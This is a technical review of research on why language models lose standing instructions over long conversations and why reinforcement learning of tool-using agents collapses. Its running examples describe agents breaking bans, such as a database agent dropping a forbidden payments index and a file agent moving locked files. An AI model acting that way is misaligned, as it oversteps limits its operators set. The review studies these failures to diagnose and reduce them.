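The best-known evidence that models do worse in long conversations concerns instructions that arrive gradually, rather than instructions given at the start and later forgotten. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the user gave the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, models kept about 95% of their score on the original instructions, so the rewording involved in splitting them explains little of the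 loss.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to find out whether models had become less able or less consistent. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score across the runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but their results varied far more from one attempt to the next.

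The loss in performance had little to do with the number of turns. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it appeared as soon as an instruction was split in two, and splitting the instruction into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. A translation task showed no clear loss, and there each turn added sentences that the model could translate one at a time.

A model that receives its task in pieces has to guess at the missing parts, or ask, and then give up its guess when the user supplies them, whereas a model that ignores a rule given in full on the first turn had everything it needed from the start. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose complete answers too early and then rely on them too much. Suppose a user asks the database agent to free disk space and mentions the payments ban only after the agent has proposed dropping a payments index. If the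 agent sticks to its plan, it has failed to revise an answer rather than drifted away from a rule it used to follow. The 39% therefore doesn't estimate how quickly a persistent constraint loses its effect.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a misunderstanding between user and model. A user who adds a detail without objecting to the last answer may seem to have approved it. In their version of the test, GPT-5.2 averaged 91% across four kinds of task when given full instructions and 48.5% when given the instructions in pieces. They then compared remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 86.9% with full instructions and 53.6% with pieces. A memory tool that retrieves earlier facts raised the lower score to 56.5%, while a second model that rewrote the conversation as one clear request raised it to 73.9%.

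If the models had just forgotten earlier details, the memory tool should have helped more. The success of rewriting is harder to interpret, because it clarified what the user meant, collected the details in one message, and kept the model's earlier wrong answers out of its input. Collecting the details helps even without clarifying what the user meant. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4% to 66.5%. Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of real users, but in this benchmark the user has supplied every piece by the end of a full conversation.

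Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*) examined the effect of the earlier answers separately. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, replaced each earlier answer with "Acknowledged." and let the model write a new final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score over five models rose by only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call tools but fell by 0.133 on programming, where the earlier drafts were apparently useful. Among 237 conversations that had gone wrong, replacing a single earlier answer improved the result in 151. Some of those gains were probably luck, because they made about six attempts per conversation and repeated runs didn't always agree.

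Newer models still perform worse when instructions come in pieces than when they come all at once. The gap was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o.

### Turns, tokens and competing demands

A longer run usually has more turns, more tokens and more things for the model to do at once, and any of these could reduce compliance. A few comparisons keep one of these factors roughly constant while another changes.

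There is little evidence that the number of turns itself affects compliance. Splitting the same instruction into eight pieces instead of two made little difference, and in *SEQUOR* models followed a rule introduced at turn 41 about as well as one introduced at turn 1. In McMillan's sessions, compliance was more closely related to the number of functions written than to the number of turns.

To test the effect of token count, Li and colleagues repeated the word "Acknowledged." until each replacement was as long as the answer it replaced. In the 264 conversations where they compared long and short filler, scores rose by 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short. Extra text alone did no measurable harm, at least in short conversations with repetitive filler. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested tool-using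 agents for up to 25 turns and found that failures rose with the number of tokens but not with the number of turns. The agents stopped following bans but kept including required items, the reverse of Mittal's result.

Mittal's data allow a rough comparison of two tasks of similar length. A message with a news article to summarise and one with five arithmetic problems each came to about 1,500 tokens, including the reply. The summary lowered compliance by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, and the arithmetic lowered it by 17 to 20. The arithmetic scores have margins of error of about 13 points, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the arithmetic, which was the heavier workload, lowered compliance more in all three models.

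The scoring can exaggerate the effect of adding rules, because *SEQUOR* counts a reply as correct only if it obeys every active rule. If the chance of obeying each of three independent rules fell by 26%, the chance of obeying all three would fall by 59%, since 0.74³ = 0.41. The actual fall with three rules was 38%, so it isn't evidence that the rules interfered with one another.

An engineer could test the effects of turn count, text length and a conflicting goal separately on the database agent. The first test would put many short, routine turns between the payments ban and a request that encourages the agent to break it. The second would put one very large query result there instead. The third would add only a disk-space target that the agent can hardly reach without touching the payments indexes. Each test needs the same final request and a fresh run for comparison.

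## Why an instruction still in context loses its effect

When the database agent drops a payments index while the ban is still in its context, the cause must lie in how the model uses the text. Researchers have proposed that the rule may receive a smaller share of the model's attention as text accumulates, that the model may imitate its own earlier lapses, or that the latest request may outweigh a rule from the start of the run. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, shortening the context would help if the rule was getting too little attention, but would do little if the latest request was leading the agent to the payments tables.

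### The share of attention on the system prompt

According to the attention explanation, the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows, and how well the model follows the prompt depends on that share. Restoring the share should therefore make the model follow the prompt again.

If every token gets equal weight, a system prompt's share of the attention shrinks as the context grows, even though the prompt is still there. A 200-token prompt gets 10% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 100,000.

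In a real model, attention weights vary with how well each earlier token matches what the model is computing. To keep a 10% share among 100,000 tokens, each prompt token would need about 55 times the weight of any other token. The weights are exponentials of the scores, so this takes a score advantage of only ln 55, or about 4. A model could in principle learn to give a ban on the payments schema that advantage whenever it writes a query about payments. Models also put a lot of weight on certain tokens that carry little information, called attention sinks, often including the very first token. How fast the share falls, and whether that matters, therefore has to be measured.

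### Two chatbots in conversation

The attention explanation of drift goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French," and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one of them at a given round, they replaced the other's message with a fixed question and had a small program score the answer between 0 and 1. For the French rule, the score was a language detector's confidence that the reply was in French. The results average 200 conversations, with prompts paired at random from the benchmark's 100. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

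They then added up the attention weights on all system-prompt tokens while LLaMA2-7B wrote its replies. In the attention head they plotted (a head is one of the separate weightings in a layer), the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant within a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Under equal weighting, the share would decline smoothly with every new token, regardless of who wrote it, so simple dilution doesn't describe this pattern.

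They try to explain this pattern with a mathematical argument about a simplified transformer, which has attention but lacks several other parts of a real model. Each token is represented as a vector, and they assume that the system prompt's vectors all lie within a narrow cone of directions. Attention mixes vectors using positive weights, so if each head's own transformation also keeps vectors inside the cone, everything the model writes stays approximately inside it. The user's tokens can point outside the cone, and each one that does widens it. The range of possible outputs therefore grows when the user writes and stays stable while the model is writing.

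The proof has little bearing on real conversations. If user tokens point in random directions, the cone fills the whole space with probability 1 − η after 4D + 2 ln(1/η) tokens, where D is the number of dimensions. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so reaching 99% probability takes almost 32,800 tokens, eight times the model's context window. Even a wider range of possible outputs still includes those that follow the instruction. Mittal also found many replies that followed a formatting rule in one part and broke it in the next, which should not happen if only text from outside the model weakened a rule's effect.

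Li, Liu and colleagues measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter model but attention in the 7-billion-parameter one, and they say they have shown only that obedience and attention decline together. Showing that obedience depends on attention would require an experiment that changes the attention.

### Forcing attention back onto the prompt

Their method for doing so, split-softmax, changes the weights after the model has computed them. Let π be the system prompt's total share and k a setting between 0 and 1:

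new weight of a prompt token = old weight × πᵏ / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

The prompt's share changes from π to πᵏ, and the weights still sum to one. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%, and a share of 0.2% becomes 4.5%, so the prompt's share falls by a factor of 7 instead of 50 as the context grows. Setting k to 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and smaller values make the intervention stronger.

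In 16-turn conversations, split-softmax made LLaMA2-70B-chat follow its prompt more closely, but stronger settings also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages had the same tradeoff, as did classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. For the same drop in MMLU score, the model followed its prompt at least as closely with split-softmax as with either of the other methods.

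This shows that extra attention to an instruction can make a model follow it better, but not that lost attention caused the drift, since the extra weight might help at any point in a conversation. Split-softmax compared best with repetition in the early turns, when little attention had been lost, and repetition did better later. This comparison is imperfect because repetition also adds more copies of the prompt as the conversation goes on.

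*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tested the explanation more directly, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how much its internal vectors still differed after t tokens of that text. This difference, which could only come from the prompts, shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers of trained models. With α = 0.65, the difference falls to 22% of its earlier size when the text becomes ten times as long.

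Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt tokens by the logarithm of the ratio of context length to prompt length. If all tokens otherwise had equal scores, a 200-token prompt's share of attention would hardly fall as the context grew, from 53% at 2,000 tokens to 50% at 100,000. In the last layer measured of a small trained model, 56% of the difference now remained when there was ten times as much text, compared with 30% under an equally strong control boost that didn't target the prompt. Both boosts made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 16% with the prompt boost and 10% with the control.

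Dilution does weaken the trace of a prompt inside these small models, but its link to obedience is weaker. A mild version of the boost made models follow instructions better, although they also started repeating the instruction in their answers. But in conversations of several turns, a boost that grew with the context did no better than a constant one of the same average size. If drift came mainly from the prompt's falling share of attention, the growing boost should have done better. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention in general, which fits the early gains from split-softmax.

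Xiang also found that raw attention weights are a poor measure of a prompt's influence, because the sinks dominate them. The total that Li, Liu and colleagues tracked includes the first token, so it may partly measure a sink. The same problem affects *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026), which proposes falling attention to the prompt as one of three warning signs that a model is losing its instructions.

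### Imitating its own history

A language model continues text in the way that best fits what came before. Developers rely on this when they put worked examples in a prompt. In a long run, the model's own outputs also act as examples, so if one of them breaks an instruction, the model may be more likely to break it again.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. On every turn the user named one word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model in one comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

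A constant error rate would also ruin long runs. A model that is right 99% of the time completes 100 turns without a mistake in only 37% of runs, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. But here the error rate rose. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer count as wrong.

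The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so length can't explain the difference. With an error-free history, models of over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, while smaller models lost some accuracy from length alone. Errors in the history still made the large models less accurate, but they didn't affect Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models have less to copy because the history leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns.

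Breaking a rule is different from adding numbers wrongly, and Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) give an example with a standing instruction in *Computation, Not Memory*, although they were studying something else. Their agent moves log files into an archive and must never touch locked ones. Its system prompt also tells it to write its reasoning before each command. In one set of runs, they used a plain-text format without the usual chat markers and varied whether the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in the history. They tested Qwen3-8B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

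| | Turns with almost no reasoning, history shows only commands | Turns with almost no reasoning, history includes reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82% | 16% |
| Post-trained model | 87% | 13% |

"Almost no reasoning" means fewer than 20 characters. The instruction to reason was in the context in both conditions, but the models followed it far less often in the commands-only condition. If dilution were the cause, they should have followed it more often there, because the context was shorter and the instruction had a larger share of attention under equal weighting. The models behaved as if the bare commands were examples of the expected reply. They also targeted locked files more often in this condition. For the post-trained model, 17.7% of attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, against 7.6% with the reasoning kept.

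The effect depends on format and training. When the same post-trained model used its normal chat format, with its separate block for reasoning, it reasoned on every turn even though the program deleted its earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that models that reasoned only because the prompt asked for it stopped once their old reasoning was gone from the history, while models trained to reason on every turn continued.

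Agents may also pay less attention to the system prompt partly because they imitate their own earlier replies. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that as a run got longer, agents paid more attention to their earlier replies and less to the system prompt, while their attention to user inputs, which included the results of their actions, stayed about the same. When writing the tenth token of a new reply, for example, an agent tended to attend heavily to tokens around the tenth place in its earlier replies, as one would expect if it were copying them.

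Their remedy is to delete all but the latest round whenever the history reaches 12 rounds, then let the history grow again. Over eight kinds of task, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to 68.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B (68.8). Clearing the history both removes the agent's old replies and shortens the context, so a reduction in either imitation or dilution could explain these gains. A second experiment kept the full history and trained the models to prefer the replies they would give with a short one. With the full history, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.4 to 59.0 but slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's, from 48.3 to 47.9.

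The replay experiments in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* separated the effect of content from that of length, and length made no difference. But a model's history can also help it. On tasks with a simple right or wrong outcome, Li, Li and colleagues found that replacing the earlier answers with filler turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. The effect of removing a single answer was almost unrelated to how close it was to the final request. In the one model they examined internally, how much attention an earlier answer received also didn't predict whether removing it would help.

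If models imitate their history, replies that follow a rule should help preserve it. An agent that has answered in French for 40 turns has 40 French examples to copy. A ban gives the agent no such examples, because a history without, say, payments queries looks the same with or without the ban. This could be one reason the agents in Gamage's tests kept including required items but stopped following bans.

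### Competition from the latest request

The remaining explanation is that the current demands of the user or the environment may compete with the earlier instruction. If the agent learns from the latest message that the disk is nearly full and that the largest unused index is in the payments schema, both facts favour dropping that index, and the only thing against it is a one-sentence instruction from the start of the run.

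Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, name all three problems. Attention dilution occurs when a growing amount of less relevant text surrounds the useful information. In attention pollution, earlier errors or distracting content interfere with later replies, including when the model imitates its past lapses. Attention drift is the loss of a standing constraint's influence as the local topic changes. An earlier version, *Rhea* (2025), describes drift as a shift of focus from global instructions to locally relevant content. Although the names refer to attention, the evidence for these problems comes mainly from scoring the replies.

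In their example, a user tells the model to begin every response with the letter "o". The model replies "ok" and also starts its next answer, about unjust laws, with "ok". It then starts an answer about sports and unity with "Sports", and a product description with "Introducing". When the model first broke the rule, the conversation was still short and all its earlier replies had followed the rule, so neither dilution nor imitation explains the lapse well. The question about sports made "Sports" a natural first word. One conversation is weak evidence, however, and the model may never have been able to follow such a rule reliably.

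A standing rule often shares no words with the request it should govern, so the model may give it less attention when matching the current text against earlier tokens. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Patel and colleagues argue that attention lacks "executive control", the ability to strengthen focus on a task as competing material builds up.

In an experiment with a different aim, Li, Liu and colleagues noticed that a chatbot conversing with another gradually adopted the other's instructions as well as losing its own, even though it had seen only messages written under those instructions. Recent text from another party can therefore shape a chatbot's behaviour, although the chatbot could have been imitating the conversation as a whole.

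Xiang compared connected text with the same kind of text with its sentences shuffled. In a model with a billion parameters, increasing the amount of text tenfold left about 26% of the difference between two prompts when the text was connected and about 34% when it was shuffled. The amount of text was the same in both cases, so dilution by length does not explain why less of the difference remained with connected text. Xiang suggests that connected text gives the model relevant recent material that displaces the prompt, but did not test this.

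In the normal chat version of Mouseli and Moayedi's task, agents that acted without reasoning never tried to move a locked file until a background process announced that it had changed a lock. After that, they tried to move locked files even when those files' locks had never changed. For Qwen3-8B, 12.8% of attempts on files with unchanged locks broke the rule. The runs lasted at most eight turns, so the context was short. The announcements may have interfered with the agent's use of older facts, but later turns also differ from earlier ones in other ways.

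The most direct test of whether competing requests weaken an instruction is Kruthof's control condition, which kept the number of turns the same and changed only the request, removing the pressure for novelty. Adherence improved only modestly, so competing requests explained only part of the violations.

### What the explanations predict

The three explanations differ in what they predict when an engineer questions the model, edits its history or repeats the rule.

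| Explanation | Can the model still state the rule? | Replacing past lapses with correct outputs of equal length | Repeating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling share of attention | Less reliably as text accumulates, unless the question draws attention back to the rule | No effect | Helps until new text dilutes the copy too |
| Imitation of its own history | Yes | Helps a lot | Helps less while the lapses remain |
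| Competition from recent requests | Yes | Helps little, because the request is unchanged | Helps most right beside the request |

Tests of whether models can recall their instructions have produced the most data, but they do the least to distinguish between the explanations. Zhu and Yuan found that models can usually state the rules they break, which both the imitation and competition explanations predict. The attention explanation is also consistent with this result, because a question about the rules directs the model's attention to them in a way that an ordinary request doesn't.

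A model may use different information when it recalls an instruction than when it acts. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was almost always right about whether a file was locked if the lock hadn't changed. Yet in the runs without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were attempts on files that the history plainly described as locked, with no later change. Mouseli and Moayedi copied internal activations between two versions of a history that differed in one lock. The model's answer to a question about the lock depended mostly on the tokens of the question, whereas its command depended more on the earlier history. A correct answer in a copy of a run is therefore weak evidence about what guided the action in the original.

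Experiments that edit the history are more informative. Sinha and colleagues changed only the errors and kept the length constant. Their result fits the imitation account and contradicts a pure attention account, at least for arithmetic in models that don't reason first. Hong and colleagues measured obedience to standing instructions, which they kept in a separate store. The score was 6.63 out of 10 when they kept all the model's replies and 7.89 when they discarded them all, but discarding them also shortened the context. The central prediction of the imitation account is still untested for persistent constraints on agents, because none of these experiments replaced a tool-using agent's forbidden call with a permitted one of the same length and checked whether the agent broke the ban again.

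If the database agent has already dropped the payments index, removing that call from the history doesn't bring the index back, and an agent that can't see that it dropped the index has no reason to restore it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for agents imitating errors in their history comes from invented histories with no environment behind them. In its experiments with a persistent environment, removing the error from the history made agents do worse when the error's effects remained.

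Repeating the rule works, but all three explanations predict some benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues got good results late in conversations by repeating the system prompt, and reminders also reduced drift in tests by Dongre and colleagues. Neither study ran an experiment that could tell the explanations apart, which would have to place the same copy of the rule at different distances from the request, or repeat the rule with and without earlier lapses in the history.

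One result suggests that a model can break a rule even when the relevant facts are right beside the decision. When Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of all the locks just before Qwen3-8B's command, the share of its attempts that targeted locked files fell from 49% to 32%. When the model wrote its own reasoning there instead, the share fell to 6%. Filler of the same length as the reasoning had no clear effect. The table listed the locks but did not restate the rule, so the experiment did not directly test reminders. But neither distance nor dilution can explain the errors that remained with the table, because the model had just read which files were locked. It still had to apply the rule to its next command, and it did this far more reliably when it reasoned first.

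## How reinforcement learning can turn format errors into collapse

Small error rates compound over a long run. If the database agent has an independent 1% chance of writing a broken tool call on each turn, 63% of its 100-turn rollouts contain at least one format error. With a 0.1% chance per turn, 9.5% do. A model that seldom breaks the format can therefore still produce training data in which most rollouts contain a broken call. RL usually gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

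Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently. At 1% per turn, a 130-turn rollout should contain one or two errors, but the agent in Zhang and colleagues' logs that kept shortening "parameter" to "param" made 65. Clustering leaves fewer rollouts with errors. If errors come in runs of ten and average one per 100 turns, only about 10% of 100-turn rollouts contain any. But an agent that makes ten bad calls in a row is more likely to fail the task, and training then penalises its good calls along with its broken ones.

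One reason errors cluster is that a broken call stays in the context, where the model may imitate it. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes another, found while training models to solve maths problems by running Python code. Tool results, such as a Python error message, can look very different from anything the model would write itself. After such a result, the model's predictions are less certain, and it more often samples a token to which it gave a very low probability. That token becomes part of the context for the next turn, making the context even more unusual for the model. In one rollout plotted in the paper, the model's own tokens were mostly probable in turn 1, improbable stretches appeared in turns 2 and 3, and turn 4 was nonsense.

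### Control tokens take over

Hao and colleagues studied a collapse by tracking the tokens that structure a tool call. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent calls several tools over a conversation. A hundred questions were ordinary, a hundred lacked a function that the agent needed, and a hundred lacked a parameter. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if its calls and the final state of the environment both passed a check against the reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

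Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states:

| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | An opening tag, valid JSON and a closing tag, with nothing stray inside |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text without tool tags, then the marker that ends the turn |
| Text pollution | Text with stray or incomplete tool tags, or a call with an end marker inside it |
| Collapsed | An opening tool tag followed at once by the end marker |

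The tags and the end marker are control tokens, which determine how the program treats the text around them. Early in training, the Qwen2.5 model kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Then fragments of tool tags began to appear in its replies. The probability of the control tokens kept rising until the model mostly opened a tool call and ended its turn without writing anything in between. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply and stayed high. The average score on test questions fell from 3.5% before training to 0% for the Qwen2.5 model, and from 12.5% to 1.5% for the Qwen3 model.

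Hao and colleagues document this shift but don't derive it from the training formula. The high frequency of the control tokens probably contributes to it. Every call contains the opening tag and every turn ends with the marker, so the update from almost every rollout involves these tokens, while few rollouts contain the name of a particular index. If the updates are slightly biased in one direction, the effect builds up fastest on the most frequent tokens.

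They also suggest that the model cuts the interaction short to maximise its reward or avoid penalties. That doesn't fit their reward, which gives a collapsed rollout 0, the lowest possible score. The model's failure to recover is easier to explain. Once all the rollouts for a question have collapsed, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty still pulls the model back towards the original, and Hao and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of just 0.0001. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, warns that the training loss can then be close to zero, which an engineer might mistake for success.

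### Adding correct examples to the training

Hao and colleagues then tried several ways to teach the model the structure that the reward alone didn't preserve. The simplest was SFT on correct tool calls before RL. In off-policy supervision, the reference solution replaced one of the model's eight rollouts for each question. In hint-based guidance, the model wrote two of the eight rollouts with a hint in its prompt, which the program removed before the update.

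The remaining two methods interleave periods of RL with periods of SFT. Erroneous trajectory supervision collects the questions on which every rollout failed and trains the model on their reference solutions. Process reflection supervision does the same and adds analyses of the model's rollouts written by a stronger model, GPT-5-mini.

They tested both models on unused BFCL questions. They also tested the Qwen2.5 model on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, once in the call format used in training and once in ACEBench's own format. All scores are percentages:

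| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| RL only | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT only | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Off-policy supervision | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| Hint-based guidance | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Interleaved, failed questions | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
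| Interleaved, with reflections | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The second row is the main evidence that the skill survived the collapse. After RL, the Qwen2.5 model scored 0% on ACEBench in the familiar format, but 24.8% when the prompt asked for ACEBench's format, almost as high as before training. Both tests used the same weights, so the model could still choose a tool and fill in its arguments. But the evidence covers only short tasks. On ACEBench's multi-turn questions in its own format, the model scored 0% both before and after RL, so those questions can't show whether multi-turn skill would survive.

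Interleaved SFT was the only approach that kept both models well above their starting scores after RL. SFT reinforces complete calls, including their closing tags, without needing a successful rollout. Repeating it restores the structure before RL can distort it too far. It also trains the model on questions where every rollout failed, which provide no learning signal for RL. A single period of SFT at the start can't repair the structure later, and the Qwen3 model trained this way collapsed to 0%.

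Part of the gain has little to do with stability. SFT alone raised the Qwen2.5 model from 3.5% to 16.8%, so much of the interleaved method's 20.0% comes from the examples. The reflections also add help from a much stronger model. Hao and colleagues scored the final version of each model, so a run that did well until it collapsed near the end counts as a failure.

The same repetition explains the poor results on an unfamiliar format. Every SFT example used the same tags, so training made the model more likely to use them when calling a tool, even if the prompt asked for another syntax. After SFT alone, the Qwen2.5 model scored 24.1% on ACEBench in the familiar format and 0% in ACEBench's own. The interleaved methods scored 8.8% and 12.0% in ACEBench's format, less than half of the untrained model's 26.0%. Unlike SFT, RL had damaged performance in the format used for training but not in ACEBench's.

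Off-policy supervision and hints probably failed because they trained the model on text it would not have written in that context. A hint such as "check the reports schema first" makes the right query likely. Training then removes the hint and treats the query as the model's own, even though the model may have been very unlikely to write it without the hint. Hao and colleagues found a much higher KL divergence in these runs than in ordinary RL.

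### Turns with neither a call nor an answer

Xue and colleagues' explanation of collapse also starts with improbable tokens. They call a turn void if it contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The model may have written half a program, repeated itself, or generated the end marker too early. A void turn wastes a little time in the rollout but does more damage during training, because the update for an improbable token can be very large.

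Training computes a gradient, the direction and size of the change in the model's weights. For a single token with probability P, one part of the gradient's size is

√(1 − 2P + the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If it draws the likely one, the result is √(1 − 1.8 + 0.82) = 0.14. If the probabilities are instead 0.999 and 0.001 and the model draws the unlikely one, the result is √(1 − 0.002 + 0.998) = 1.41, ten times as much. The result can't go above that, so the formula explains why updates stay large but not why they grow without limit.

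The explosion comes from a correction that most methods apply. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers usually make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts, and training compensates by multiplying each token's advantage by the importance ratio:

importance ratio = the token's probability under the current model / its probability when the model wrote it

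If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10. The usual methods ignore changes beyond a limit, often around 20%, but only when the update would push the probability further in the same direction. If a token has become more likely but has a negative advantage, the full ratio applies. Failed rollouts also have the most improbable tokens, so the largest ratios tend to occur with negative advantages.

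Void turns also distort credit assignment, because the good turns before a breakdown receive the same negative advantage as the breakdown. Xue and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to avoid long interactions and answer in a single turn.

Their remedy is to exclude every rollout that contains a void turn from the update. With it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.5% on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 20.8% for ordinary multi-turn training. Filtering by the symptoms worked less well, giving 23.3% when they excluded the least probable tokens and 26.3% when they excluded those with the highest ratios. Stopping a rollout at its first void turn, but still training on it, gave 26.1%. The gain therefore came mostly from excluding failed rollouts from the update, and less from the time saved by stopping early.

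The rule depends on void turns being a reliable sign of trouble, which they usually are in a maths task with a Python tool. But if the database agent asks the user which schema to clean, that turn also has no call and no final answer, and excluding the rollout would remove a sensible action from training. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their indicator may not carry over to other tasks.

### When all rollouts look alike

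A model can also deteriorate while its outputs stay well formed. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on simple games, including a box-pushing puzzle and a walk across a slippery frozen lake. Scores improved and then often collapsed. In a gambling game, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what each choice might mean, but later repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted response, so a format penalty doesn't prevent this kind of collapse.

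RL learns from differences between rollouts, so it has nothing to learn from when they repeat each other. In one frozen-lake run, the spread of rewards among rollouts of the same task dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not drop until step 90. In the gambling game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient spiked at step 170. Once such spikes began, the models rarely recovered. However, a small spread does not always signal collapse, because it also occurs when a model has mastered a task and every rollout succeeds.

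Wang and colleagues responded by training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. In the frozen-lake game, keeping the most varied 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it throughout the run. These results come from training with a critic; the filter helped only modestly without one.

Excluding uninformative groups doesn't create informative ones. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculated how often a group of n rollouts contains both successes and failures if each succeeds with probability p:

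share of mixed groups = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with a success rate of p = 0.05, about 34% of eight-rollout groups would be mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. With 32 rollouts per group, the share rises to 81%. Hao and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5 model had a 3.5% success rate, at which only about a quarter of eight-rollout groups would be mixed.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it also gives a single success among n rollouts a large advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of eight and 5.6 in a group of 32. Any broken call in that rollout is reinforced just as strongly, and with only a few mixed groups in each batch, there may be no other rollout to offset that reinforcement.

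### How tool calls come to carry the blame

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* identifies a condition under which training punishes tool calls in failed rollouts more than it rewards them in successful ones. The analysis concerns the variant of GRPO that averages rewards over turns, in which the advantages of all turns in a group add up to zero. Even so, the advantages of all tool-call tokens add up to a negative number whenever failed rollouts contain more of those tokens per turn than successful ones.

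For example, suppose one rollout succeeds (reward 1) in two turns with 40 tool-call tokens, and another fails (reward 0) in four turns with 120. The average reward over the six turns is 1/3, and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each token in the success has an advantage of (1 − 1/3) / 0.47 = +1.41, and each token in the failure has (0 − 1/3) / 0.47 = −0.71. These advantages sum to zero over turns (2 × 1.41 − 4 × 0.71 ≈ 0) but to about −28 over tool-call tokens (40 × 1.41 − 120 × 0.71). Training therefore makes tool calls less likely on balance, even if every call in the failed rollout was correct and the mistake was in the reasoning that followed.

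Failed calls make the imbalance worse, because models tend to try again on the next turn. Each retry adds tool-call tokens to a rollout that is already more likely to fail, and if the rollout does fail, a successful retry gets the same negative advantage as the call it repairs. Training can therefore penalise an agent for recovering from a format error, even though recovery would stop errors from clustering. Averaging the update over all tokens in the batch gives these long failed rollouts extra weight. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

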